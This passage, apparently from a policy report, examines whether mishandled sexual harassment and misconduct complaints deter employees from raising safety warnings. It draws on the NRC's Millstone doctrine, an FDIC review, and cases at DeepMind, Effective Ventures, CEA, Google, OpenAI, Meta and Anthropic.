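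Millstone is good evidence that punishing some workers for raising safety concerns can discourage others from raising theirs. It is much weaker evidence that mishandling other kinds of complaints has the same effect. The company did mishandle misconduct by letting managers get away with retaliation, but the managers were retaliating against workers for raising safety concerns. Even someone who sees misconduct complaints and safety dissent as separate problems would expect that to discourage other employees from speaking up about safety. The NRC's order did not examine whether mishandling a complaint of sexual harassment, or of bullying unrelated to safety, had the same effect.

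Northeast's reformed concerns programme accepted any concern from an employee or contractor, including ones about personnel matters. If employees trusted it more by 1999, the reason might have been better treatment of safety concerns, better treatment of personnel complaints, or new managers working under close supervision.

The NRC has continued to apply its doctrine since Millstone. Utility Dive describes a case in which a federal court found that a contractor for the energy company PSEG had dismissed a security manager at a nuclear site after he raised concerns about staffing. A jury awarded him $400,000. The NRC held PSEG responsible for its contractor's actions and gave it 30 days to explain how it would prevent a chilling effect on other workers. PSEG responded that its employees do raise concerns when they see them. As at Millstone, the dismissed worker had raised a concern about the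 plant's operation, not about harassment.

### The US bank regulator

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits in the United States and supervises thousands of banks. Its examiners look for signs that a bank is unsafe, so an examiner who stays quiet could contribute to a bank failure.

In November 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported widespread sexual harassment at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and a committee of the agency's board hired the law firm Cleary Gottlieb to investigate. The firm opened a hotline, interviewed 167 current and former employees in addition to people who contacted the hotline, and reviewed thousands of documents. *Report for the Special Review Committee of the Board of Directors* (Kim, Park and Mainoo, 2024) counts 541 hotline reports, 510 of them within the review's scope. The FDIC had close to 6,000 employees, according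 to Axios' *FDIC is a workplace rife with sexual harassment, independent probe alleges* (2024). That is roughly one report within scope for every 12 employees, though some reports came from former staff and contractors.

The agency's anti-harassment programme received 92 complaints in the nine years to 2023. Two led to suspensions, two to letters of reprimand, and 12 to counselling, warnings or training. The other 76 led to no discipline, and nobody lost their job, rank or pay. Some of the complaints may have been unfounded, so it is unknown how many people should have been dismissed. But employees noticed the pattern, and one executive described the agency's response to misconduct as "pay, promote, or move them."

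Most of the people who contacted the hotline had never reported their experiences inside the FDIC. One employee told the lawyers, "The few people who did speak up are no longer at the agency." Another was so frightened that they wrote to the anonymous hotline on someone else's phone, using software to hide their location. In a 2020 survey by the FDIC's inspector general, 38 percent of those who had experienced sexual harassment said fear of retaliation had stopped them reporting it. Nearly 40 percent of all respondents did not know, or were unsure, how to report it. Kim (2024) told Congress that fear, along with unclear and distrusted reporting channels, had led to under-reporting.

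The difference between 92 complaints and 510 hotline reports exaggerates the under-reporting, because the hotline accepted a wider range of allegations, some of them many years old, and did so after heavy press coverage. Even so, the review is better evidence of same-type spillover than most workplace surveys, because employees explicitly linked their silence about misconduct to what had happened to others who spoke up.

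The board asked the lawyers to examine harassment and other interpersonal misconduct, how managers responded, and what discouraged people from reporting it. It did not ask whether the same employees also held back warnings about banks. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's later *Special Inquiry of the FDIC's Workplace Culture with Respect to Harassment* (2025) examined allegations that senior officials had personally harassed people, which is also a different question.

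Kim and colleagues' most relevant findings concern Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman. Several executives said staff worried about giving him news that might upset him and put off doing so. Some said his reactions had a "chilling" effect on open communication, but the executives said this had not ultimately kept them from reporting what they needed to. Gruenberg said he did not recall ever getting angry in meetings with employees, and others said their dealings with him were entirely professional. Kim and colleagues did not consider his conduct a root cause of the agency's harassment problems.

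If the executives were right, fear delayed bad news but didn't suppress it. A delay could be serious at an agency that deals with failing banks, but the executives attributed the delay to the chairman's temper, not to the handling of misconduct complaints.

Kim and colleagues also report that senior examiners had great power over the careers of junior examiners who were trying to qualify. A junior examiner who expected no protection from a senior examiner's harassment might also have avoided disputing that person's judgment of a bank. This kind of spillover is plausible, but the lawyers were not looking for it.

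### What carries over to AI organizations

The NRC's reasoning about chilling effects depends on how people learn from each other, so it should apply to AI researchers as much as to reactor engineers. A regulator taking the same approach could have asked OpenAI how its remaining safety staff understood the October 2026 dismissals, without first deciding whether the company had retaliated.

Francis's account of the surgeon also applies fairly well to AI safety organizations. Junior AI researchers, like the FDIC's junior examiners, may have to challenge the same senior person whose mistreatment they fear. This again makes spillover more plausible within a team than across a large company.

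Other parts of the comparison are weaker because AI organizations have less agreement about what counts as dangerous. A Millstone worker could point to a licence that required 150 hours of cooling, but an AI researcher often has only a forecast, which a manager can reject without breaking any rule. The lack of an agreed standard also makes silence harder to study. The NRC could infer that workers had stayed silent by comparing the plant with its approved design and counting the defects. Investigators at an AI company would have no approved design to compare a model with, and might not be able to tell a suppressed warning from one that nobody had thought to make.

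Doctors and nurses also have professional duties to report danger, and NHS employment terms give staff a right and a duty to raise concerns. That may help explain why so many who disliked the response to their last concern said they would raise another. AI researchers have no professional licence to lose by staying silent, so a bad experience with a complaint could discourage them more than it would a nurse. But many of them chose safety work out of conviction, which may make them speak up much as a formal duty would.

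Nuclear workers who gave up on their managers could take a technical concern to a regulator that had its own engineers and could keep a reactor shut, so allegations from Millstone still reached someone who could act on them. AI workers can also contact outside authorities, but neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act requires a company to prove, before launching a model, that its staff feel free to speak. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI also have much less freedom to talk to staff than Millstone's overseers had. If the mishandling of misconduct complaints silences people inside an AI company, fewer of their warnings are likely to reach someone outside who can stop a launch.

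## Misconduct cases at AI safety and effective altruism organizations

The best public evidence from the AI safety field comes from three misconduct cases, one at Google DeepMind and two at effective altruism organizations. The questions for each case are whether it deterred people from reporting misconduct or raising safety concerns, and whether it led them to criticize their organization in public.

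### Google DeepMind

In December 2019 a DeepMind employee filed an internal complaint that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her twice. The Financial Times reported her account in March 2022, using the pseudonym Julia, and she published an anonymous open letter to her former colleagues. *Former DeepMind employees say A.I. company mishandled serious sexual assault complaints* (Kahn, 2022) covers her account and the company's replies.

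The length of the case depends on which start and end dates are used. The Financial Times reported seven months, ending in July 2020, when DeepMind resolved the complaint after Julia had appealed the result of a first investigation. In her letter, Julia wrote that it took "almost a year". The researcher kept his job until September 2020, nine months after the formal complaint. DeepMind says that in September 2019, a year before it dismissed him, it told him to stop contacting her.

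Julia's account of the secrecy matters more for dissent than the delay does. She said DeepMind told her to stay out of the building where the researcher worked, for her own safety, but also not to tell anyone about the complaint, including her manager. Her manager therefore kept pressing her to attend meetings in that building. She also said the researcher faced no restrictions, which DeepMind denies, and that he went on contacting her. Kahn reports no reply from DeepMind on whether she could tell her manager.

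Keeping a complaint from a manager can protect the complainant's privacy. But an employee who can't tell her manager why she is missing meetings may find it harder to be frank about other things, including worrying test results, which a researcher would normally report to her manager first. Julia did not say that she had this difficulty.

DeepMind said it had investigated thoroughly and dismissed the man without severance pay. It apologized for what she had experienced and acknowledged that she had "found the process difficult". It also listed changes it had made since May 2020, including more training for investigators and more support for employees during investigations.

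Two other former employees told the Financial Times that DeepMind put its brand and the reputations of its top researchers ahead of the safety of potential victims. Matt Whaley, an officer of Unite the Union, said he had advised five DeepMind employees about sexual harassment since 2018, including Julia. They came to think that the accused person's technical skills had counted for more than their own safety. Whaley had some interest in criticizing the company because his union was trying to recruit technology workers. Non-disclosure agreements also prevented him from giving details that anyone could check. He and Julia suggested that DeepMind might investigate slowly so that employees would miss the deadline for taking a claim to a British employment tribunal. The company denied this.

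Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, left the company in 2019 after an independent investigation into allegations that he had harassed and bullied employees. He later apologized publicly for being "demanding and pretty relentless".

Nobody has shown that Julia's case deterred other misconduct reports. Employees kept going to the union for help, which could mean that they were still willing to complain or that they didn't trust human resources. Nobody has documented a lost AI safety warning in connection with the case either. Staff who believed that the company protected its best researchers from complaints might also have expected it to protect those researchers' projects from criticism, but none of them is on record saying so.

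The case led to public dissent, all of it about how the company treats complainants. For nine months after her case ended, Julia asked DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, to resolve every grievance within two months, commission outside audits of human resources, and stop asking victims of harassment to sign non-disclosure agreements. After this failed, she published her letter, hoping current employees would take up the demands.

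### The 2023 press accounts and Effective Ventures

The second case involved the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The team handles complaints from across the effective altruism movement. In 2021 a woman told Julia Wise, who worked on the team, that Owen Cotton-Barratt had behaved inappropriately towards her several years earlier.

Cotton-Barratt had run a programme for young researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI risk among other subjects. He also sat on the board of the British charity that employed Wise. CEA and several other projects were then legally part of this charity and its American counterpart, together known as Effective Ventures (EV). Wise was therefore handling a complaint against someone who had authority over her employer and was also her friend.

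Wise told the woman about the friendship, and they decided to go ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and warned several of his colleagues. Cotton-Barratt apologized to the woman, who told Wise she was relieved. Wise later heard of other incidents, some of them from Cotton-Barratt himself, but did not bring the pattern to the full boards. When Cotton-Barratt told Wise that he had recently made another woman uncomfortable, Wise did not contact that woman.

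On February 3, 2023, TIME published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), in which seven women connected to the movement said they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within it. The article described Cotton-Barratt without naming him. It prompted Wise to alert the boards, about two years after the first woman complained, and Cotton-Barratt resigned from the British board on February 11.

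The two boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the Community Health team's response. EV published the boards' conclusions in early 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. Some of these incidents happened after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. The boards also concluded that, in at least one case, he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop.

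The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from EV's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning. He accepted the restrictions and wrote that he deeply regretted his actions, which he called "wrong and harmful". He wrote that the findings gave a broadly accurate overall impression, but he disputed the finding about repeated contact and said he had written evidence against it.

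The boards found that the Community Health team had handled some reports about him reasonably and others badly. They saw no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but the team had no formal way to hand such a case to someone else and no clear rule on when to tell the boards. Wise's manager knew only some of the facts. The boards considered dismissing or suspending members of the team, but decided that the mistakes were unintentional and not serious enough for that. They ordered written policies instead. Wise apologized. She said the team now reviewed its cases every month, and that two people had written separate proposals for a recent difficult case before comparing them.

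Two of the people Wise had told about some of her concerns were board members at the time, but she spoke to one as Cotton-Barratt's colleague and to the other as her own colleague and later manager. In a small field, a board member can hear a warning in another role without the rest of the board being told. The same could happen when a researcher mentions a failed safety test to a board member over lunch.

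The case probably deterred some people from reporting misconduct, for different reasons. Wise guessed that her mistakes would make some people less comfortable coming to her. In the online discussion after Cotton-Barratt's resignation, a woman writing anonymously said she would now be scared to report misconduct to people she didn't know well, because they might destroy the accused person's life. Another commenter agreed and said they would never report anything to the Community Health team again. Others feared that sympathy for the accused would discourage reports. When EV published its findings, some commenters praised Cotton-Barratt's character, and one reader asked whether that would encourage women to speak up.

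Both fears are reasonable, and they make the deterrent effect hard to fix. A harsher response might reassure people who expect leaders to protect their friends, but silence people who only want the behaviour to stop. The first woman was satisfied with how Wise handled her complaint, but that handling failed the women who came after her.

The public discussion of the case contains no documented example of anyone withholding a warning about AI because of it. If anyone did, the most plausible reason is fear of harming their career. Wise later acknowledged that she had paid too little attention to Cotton-Barratt's influence over funding and jobs, and a young AI safety researcher who had rejected an influential man's advances might well avoid criticizing his research too. Such silence would result from the behaviour as much as from how Wise handled the complaint, and the published findings do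 not address it.

There was a lot of public dissent on the movement's online forum, which CEA runs. People argued about Wise's conflicts of interest, the fairness of the sanctions and whether the boards had weighed Cotton-Barratt's evidence. They had little information because only the boards and their lawyers had seen the full report. The boards withheld it to protect the women's anonymity and told readers to draw weaker conclusions than they would from a fuller account.

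### The Centre for Effective Altruism

In October 2024, Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, a long account of the reforms that followed these and other troubles. It included sections on streamlined whistleblowing policies and an updated anti-harassment policy. The next month, a CEA employee sent him a document that tested those policies.

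Frances Lorenz, who helped organize CEA's conferences, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment* on February 27, 2026. She says that a colleague, whom she calls Riley, wrote a document about her without her consent. In it, he gave a sexualized account of an assault she had suffered outside work, speculated about her mental health, commented on her private life and mentioned that he had twice asked her out. He sent it to Robinson, human resources, his own manager and two other colleagues. The chief operating officer and the lawyers later received it, and by the end of the case at least 11 people in an organization of about 50 had access to it.

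CEA did not tell Lorenz that the document existed. One recipient told her informally and, a few months after receiving it, read parts of it aloud to her. This colleague would not give her a copy and repeatedly asked her not to let human resources know who had told her. Lorenz went to the Community Health team, but CEA told the team to stay out of a human resources matter.

For nine months, as far as Lorenz could tell, nobody did anything to protect her. She ate lunch in her team's room or skipped it to avoid Riley. In August 2025 she complained formally to CEA's lawyers, and the director of her team pressed for an outside review. An outside lawyer decided the case, but CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews. They told Lorenz that Riley said he had only been trying to decide whether to stay at CEA, and that the document was about more than her.

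In October 2025 CEA's lawyers told Lorenz that the outside lawyer had found harassment. CEA ordered her and Riley to have no contact, promised training and new policies, and said it was taking other steps it could not disclose. But both would keep working in the same office, and Riley could still attend events Lorenz organized. Lorenz, who says CEA suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes, resigned.

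CEA's rules required managers who saw suspected harassment to act or face discipline. The first investigation did not examine the managers who had received the document. CEA's lawyers later explained that they had wanted to conclude it quickly for Lorenz's sake, but she says they never asked her whether she wanted that.

After resigning, she appealed to the board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He concluded that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He found no evidence that managers had recognized it as sexual harassment and ignored it. Lorenz has stressed this herself, and describes the failure as negligence and ignorance.

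CEA's response then changed substantially. The organization began a process that led to Riley's resignation, hired an experienced human resources manager and adopted a new policy on personal relationships at work. Robinson sent Lorenz an apology, which Lorenz considered genuine. Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims in exchange for compensation, and CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her. She had refused to sign a confidentiality clause, and the settlement did not include one. She says CEA never tried to stop her from writing about the case.

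She could not tell why the outcome had improved so much. The second finding was more serious, and that alone may explain it. But she had also told the board that she would write publicly, and a senior man in the community had contacted Robinson on her behalf. If staff conclude that leaders respond mainly to publicity and influential friends, they may take their next concern straight to outsiders, or drop it if they have no influential friends.

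### Why the recipients said nothing

None of the original recipients reported the document as harassment. Lorenz attributes this largely to cowardice. She felt that colleagues deferred to the lawyers and senior executives, and that many who saw something was wrong would not disagree with them on her behalf.

A more innocent explanation is that the recipients may have assumed somebody was dealing with the document, since they knew that human resources and the chief executive already had it. Robinson said in a public reply to Lorenz that staff had treated it as Riley's complaint about a colleague and failed to notice what else it contained. The investigator's finding that managers did not recognize sexual harassment supports this.

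The colleague who told Lorenz evidently saw that something was wrong, but she told Lorenz secretly instead of raising it openly. Her fear of human resources is the best evidence in any of the three cases that an employee kept dissent from her own organization. The mishandling of Lorenz's formal complaint can't have caused that fear, because she was afraid before it happened. She may have worried about breaking confidentiality or about how CEA treated people who caused trouble. Only the second worry would suggest that other employees were also keeping quiet.

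The same could happen with a failed safety test. If a report goes to the chief executive and several managers at once, each may take the others' calm as a sign that the result is harmless, and a junior employee who disagrees has nobody left to tell except the board. This is a reason to name one person who must answer each report, whatever its subject.

### Two chilling effects

Robinson apologized to Lorenz and said that CEA, including him, had made serious mistakes. He explained that an employer has to keep complaints confidential, take them seriously and avoid retaliating against the people who make them, partly so that other employees are not afraid to complain. CEA had followed this process too narrowly, he wrote, and should have investigated the document without waiting for Lorenz to act. He said he could not legally disclose more.

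Lorenz did not accept the explanation. She thought it was misleading to call Riley's document a confidential complaint, because he had sent it to five people. Another commenter asked about the opposite chilling effect, on employees who had watched several managers leave a colleague unprotected for nine months.

CEA could have protected Riley's right to complain and still addressed what he had written about Lorenz. Lorenz proposed that human resources should have stopped the document from circulating, asked Riley to resubmit his complaint without the private material, and treated his conduct towards her separately. An employee with a legitimate complaint would lose nothing under this approach. It would also suit a safety concern raised alongside insults or gossip about a colleague, because managers could investigate the danger without excusing the insults or gossip.

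Some commenters disputed parts of the criticism. One, who later deleted the comments, argued that most of what Lorenz called institutional failure was normal practice, since an employer should not alert the subject of a complaint or punish the person who made it. This commenter also pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen the document, and thought CEA deserved credit for paying for her lawyer and leaving her free to write. Another thought human resources was right to share the document with the chief operating officer and the lawyers, who would need to evaluate it. A third defended people who mention a colleague's private troubles out of concern, but did not defend Riley.

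The point about normal practice fits this case poorly, though it has some merit in general. Robinson did not say that Riley's complaint was about Lorenz, and her partner wrote that she and Riley had shared no projects and that no manager had ever raised a concern about her behaviour. Even if the complaint had been about her, two outside lawyers had concluded that the document was harassment. The public knows the document's contents mainly through Lorenz, but Robinson's reply did not contradict her description and called the private material "inappropriate and excessive".

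### What the case did to reporting and dissent

The most direct evidence that the case deterred misconduct reports is an anonymous reader's comment. The reader said they knew of similar or worse incidents in effective altruism, AI safety and the overlapping rationalist community, and had planned to report them to CEA, but would no longer do so because of Lorenz's account. If the comment is sincere, this is same-type spillover beyond CEA. However, it is only one person's statement of intent, and the reader may have reported the incidents elsewhere.

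Lorenz also wrote that many women had told her about harassment they had never reported to the Community Health team. Most of these women must have had earlier reasons for not reporting, because her case was not yet public.

The record of the CEA case does not show that any AI safety warning was lost. Lorenz, Robinson and the commenters were discussing how CEA treats people, and CEA builds no AI models, so any effect on AI safety would be indirect. Lorenz now works at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, and still considers AI risk extremely important. She has become more outspoken since leaving CEA, at least about harassment, which is the opposite of what a general chilling effect would produce. But people who go on to campaign are the easiest to notice, and any former colleagues who became more cautious would go unnoticed.

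The case produced more dissent from current staff than either of the others. At least five people who said they worked at CEA posted sympathetic comments under Lorenz's account, on the forum that CEA runs. Another, who also seems to have worked there, took the greater risk of publicly criticizing the chief executive, writing that parts of Robinson's explanation read as defensive and that a shorter apology would have been better. If CEA staff had a shared habit of silence, it had clearly broken down by then. The independent findings may have helped, since staff who spoke up no longer had to decide whom to believe.

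In *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), a former colleague named Sarah Gokhale says she left CEA because of how badly it had handled the case. She criticized the handling in her exit interview, but says nobody passed this on to the leadership. The post includes no reply from CEA. If she is right, CEA lost an employee willing to criticize it just after promising to improve, and its leaders never received her criticism. Gokhale had worked on CEA's AI events as well as its main conferences, and now works for Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work. Departures like hers can weaken dissent at one organization while moving it to another with more influence.

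Gokhale, Lorenz and a third woman announced in that post, on October 25, 2026, that they were collecting reports of harassment and discrimination, particularly in AI safety. They interview people in confidence and share nothing without permission. They plan to use the reports to persuade funders to require minimum standards from the organizations they support, and to draft an open letter that others in the field can sign. Going to funders makes sense if complainants no longer trust employers, because it is harder for a nonprofit to ignore a major donor than a former employee.

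### Whether the rates are above normal

People in and around effective altruism have argued since 2023 about whether these cases reveal an unusual problem. The women in Alter's article described a toxic culture. In the discussion of Lorenz's case, one commenter thought effective altruism organizations had far more scandals than average in which leaders failed to do the obvious thing, and blamed this on young managers with little outside experience. Another doubted that other institutions handle sexual misconduct any better, and pointed to churches, schools and universities that had covered up much worse.

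They were partly arguing about different rates. Harassment could be more common than elsewhere, leaders could mishandle a larger share of complaints, or a larger share of mishandled complaints could become public. Only the first two would mean that the movement treats people worse. The third could result from good practices, such as publishing findings, as EV did, or settling without a confidentiality clause, as CEA did.

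Seven accounts cannot establish how common sexual harassment is in the community. At the rate Smidt and colleagues found among American employees, about 390 of every 1,000 people would experience sexual harassment, broadly defined, each year. A journalist could therefore find seven women with serious accounts in a community of several thousand people even if it were no worse than an ordinary workplace. The accounts also do not rule out that it is worse, since nobody knows how many women kept quiet.

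Private warnings have the same limitation. *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) describes a closely guarded list that circulates among women in Silicon Valley. The list covers the technology industry in general, and outsiders can't test the allegations or compare their number with the number of men in the industry. It suggests that some women find warning each other more useful than making formal complaints, but it helps only those who know someone willing to share it.

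The reports that Lorenz and her colleagues are collecting will not show how common misconduct is, because people with bad experiences have the most reason to volunteer. A survey of everyone at a sample of AI safety organizations could, if enough people answered and it used the same questions as surveys of other workplaces. Lorenz and her colleagues could still use their interviews to learn whether people who describe a mishandled complaint, or colleagues who knew about it, later kept quiet about a dangerous model. But the published request for reports covers only harassment and discrimination.

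## What has stopped or carried safety warnings at AI companies

The misconduct cases at AI organizations caused much public anger, but there is no documented case of a safety warning being lost as a result. Another way to look for such a loss is to start with the warnings. Since 2018, staff of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have publicly warned about their employers' technology, and many have described what nearly stopped them. At Google and Meta, the handling of sexual misconduct played a part.

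### Google, 2018 to 2021

In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after an employee accused him of sexual misconduct. The newspaper said Google had found the accusation credible. Rubin denied the accusation and disputed the account of his pay. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company had fired 48 people for sexual harassment in two years and had given none of them an exit package. On November 1 about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices around the world, by the organizers' count.

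The walkout is some evidence against the view that mishandling misconduct silences people. Thousands of Google employees protested after learning how their leaders had handled it, which let anyone with private doubts see how many colleagues shared them. Besides better treatment of complainants, the organizers asked for an employee representative on the board, who would also have had a say in Google's decisions about technology. Staff saw collective pressure work within days, when Google stopped forcing employees to take individual sexual harassment claims to private arbitration. A few months later it did the same for other disputes.

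However, Google's employees already knew how to organize. Earlier in 2018, thousands had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. That summer Jack Poulson, a researcher, spent about a month asking managers about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and then resigned. AIWI credits his public campaign with helping to end the project. Protests about technology may have prepared people for the walkout over misconduct, which is the reverse of the objection's claim.

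Two of the walkout's organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker said her managers told her that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and her role at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded. Stapleton said managers told her they would demote her and dropped the plan only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating and said it often reassigns staff as its needs change. Both women left within months. If Whittaker's account is right, Google lost an in-house critic of its AI because she had helped organize a protest about harassment, and her colleagues could have learned to avoid both subjects.

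The next dispute began with a 2020 paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team together, wrote it with others. According to AIWI, Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers too late.

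Google also objected to an email in which Gebru advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because they made no difference. In the same email she described how managers had treated her paper, connecting how Google treated its people with how it treated warnings about AI. Her conclusion that arguing about the treatment of employees was futile did not stop her from saying so openly to a large group of colleagues.

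The group behind the 2018 walkout published a letter supporting Gebru, which about 7,000 people signed. This is the best evidence for the objection, because a group known for protesting misconduct helped spread dissent about AI research two years later.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and said she had tried to raise concerns about inequality and Gebru's dismissal. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, cites Gebru's and Mitchell's departures as examples of retaliation in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI also cited a breach of its information rules for its dismissals in 2026. Outsiders have not seen the files in either case.

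The Google cases show that mishandled misconduct can provoke dissent, but only under fairly specific conditions. Staff had to find out about the payment, which they did from a newspaper, and there had to be thousands of them so that no single protester stood out. Neither condition holds in a nonprofit of ten people. If only three people know that a team skipped a safety test, their colleagues can't protest about it until one of the three tells them.

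### OpenAI in 2024

The clearest obstacle to safety warnings at OpenAI was a contract that, until May 2024, required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. It also cites a LessWrong post's count of more than 500 former employees bound by such terms.

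When journalists revealed the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promise. Even if, as Altman said, the company never carried out the threat, the clause gave people a powerful reason to keep quiet because they couldn't be sure it wouldn't be used against them.

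The promise bound people who were leaving and did not stop current employees from telling a manager that a model was dangerous. It therefore helps explain why former staff rarely warned the public more than why staff stayed silent inside the company. Insiders later complained about other agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

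OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he shared his memo about the company's weak security with some board members after a security incident, and that human resources then gave him a formal warning. He says the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation".

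If his account of the warning is accurate, OpenAI used a process meant for employee misconduct to respond to a security concern. This is consistent with the view that misconduct procedures can suppress dissent, but it is unrelated to how OpenAI treated people who complained of harassment. No public account of OpenAI's troubles in 2024 connects the two.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Koch appeared, had a similar experience as an outsider. In 2022 OpenAI asked him and others to test GPT-4 before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. After consulting friends who worked in AI safety, he took his concerns to the board, and he says OpenAI removed him from the project for doing so. An employer might object as much to his consulting friends as to his going to the board. The interview does not include OpenAI's side.

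Outside testers do not fit easily into whistleblower law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies the treatment of contractors and other third parties as a central question. Transformer notes that SB 53 defines protected employees more narrowly than an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

The "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo also signed, followed in June 2024. It objected that confidentiality agreements kept the signers from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues," as quoted by The Hill. AIWI thinks Kokotajlo's disclosure helped bring about laws such as SB 53, but acknowledges that nobody knows how directly.

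OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from 3 pages to 13 and adopted, at least partly, 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations. In the new version, OpenAI still does not promise monthly updates to people who report a catastrophic risk, or quarterly reports to directors, both of which SB 53 requires. The company may do these things anyway, but employees can't tell from the policy.

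### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a policy director at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017. She warned about dangers from social media, so her case bears on AI safety only by analogy. It is still unusually useful because she raised both a misconduct claim and warnings about the company's products under the same supervisor.

In the *Complaint* (2026) that opened her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams alleges that her boss, Joel Kaplan, sexually harassed her for years. She says she avoided reporting him because she expected Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to take his side. In 2016, after a colleague had persuaded her that reporting was unwise, company investigators asked whether they should look into his conduct, and she said no. In 2017, with an investigation apparently under way, she chose to have human resources mediate a conversation with Kaplan. She says he accused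 her of starting the investigation, became hostile and took staff away from her, and that other executives blocked her transfer to another department. Meta dismissed her that August, while she was still collecting evidence.

Meta, however, told The Independent that it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that a 2017 investigation had found her allegations of harassment misleading and unfounded. Kaplan later became the company's chief global affairs officer.

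Even if her account is accurate, her silence about harassment did not spread to her other concerns. She says that during the years when she avoided complaining about Kaplan, she repeatedly tried to hire someone to deal with hate speech in Myanmar, objected to plans that would have given the Chinese government access to users' data, and asked for an independent audit of advertising aimed at emotionally vulnerable teenagers. She says executives turned down the audit, and that Kaplan told her in May 2017 to stop raising the Myanmar job. This fits the separate-problems view, which predicts that an employee can be too frightened to report her boss but still willing to argue with him about the product.

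An employer can miss a warning in other ways, though. A manager who thinks an employee has reported him may listen to her less on any subject. The employee Meta dismissed could no longer raise concerns inside the company.

She then signed a severance agreement that barred her from criticizing Meta. She says she had little choice, because the company required her to sign to keep her health insurance and claim more than $300,000 in business expenses. According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta argues that when she accepted a $780,000 payout, she also agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration.

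Meta announced that it would no longer force employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, a change Facebook first made in November 2018, the day after Google did. Wynn-Williams says she took such promises to mean that she could speak, so she reported what she had seen to financial regulators, the Justice Department and Congress. She published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025 and testified to a Senate subcommittee that April. If her account is right, a reform in the handling of harassment complaints helped to release warnings about China and teenagers, which would be an encouraging form of cross-type spillover. But this account also supports her legal case, because her lawyers argue in part that Meta cannot enforce the agreement after making those promises.

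Meta won an emergency arbitration order that stops the former executive who wrote *Careless People* from promoting the book or disparaging the company. In 2026 she sued to have the order overturned. Meta says she is using the courts to sell a book "riddled with false claims", according to FOX 29's *Ex-Meta executive sues over attempt to silence her ‘Careless People’ memoir* (2026). She claims in the lawsuit that Meta wants to frighten other potential whistleblowers. Transformer reports that, on stage in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Nobody has asked Meta's employees what conclusions they draw from this.

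### The Anthropic resignation and the July 2026 letter

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he posted his resignation letter in September 2026. He left two months before his first shares would have vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He could perhaps afford to give up the shares more easily than some colleagues, since he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

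Coxon's letter, reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He was making a forecast about the whole industry and did not claim to reveal a failure that Anthropic had hidden. Nothing in the letter or the interview suggests that the company had stopped him from raising concerns, or that its handling of misconduct had anything to do with his departure.

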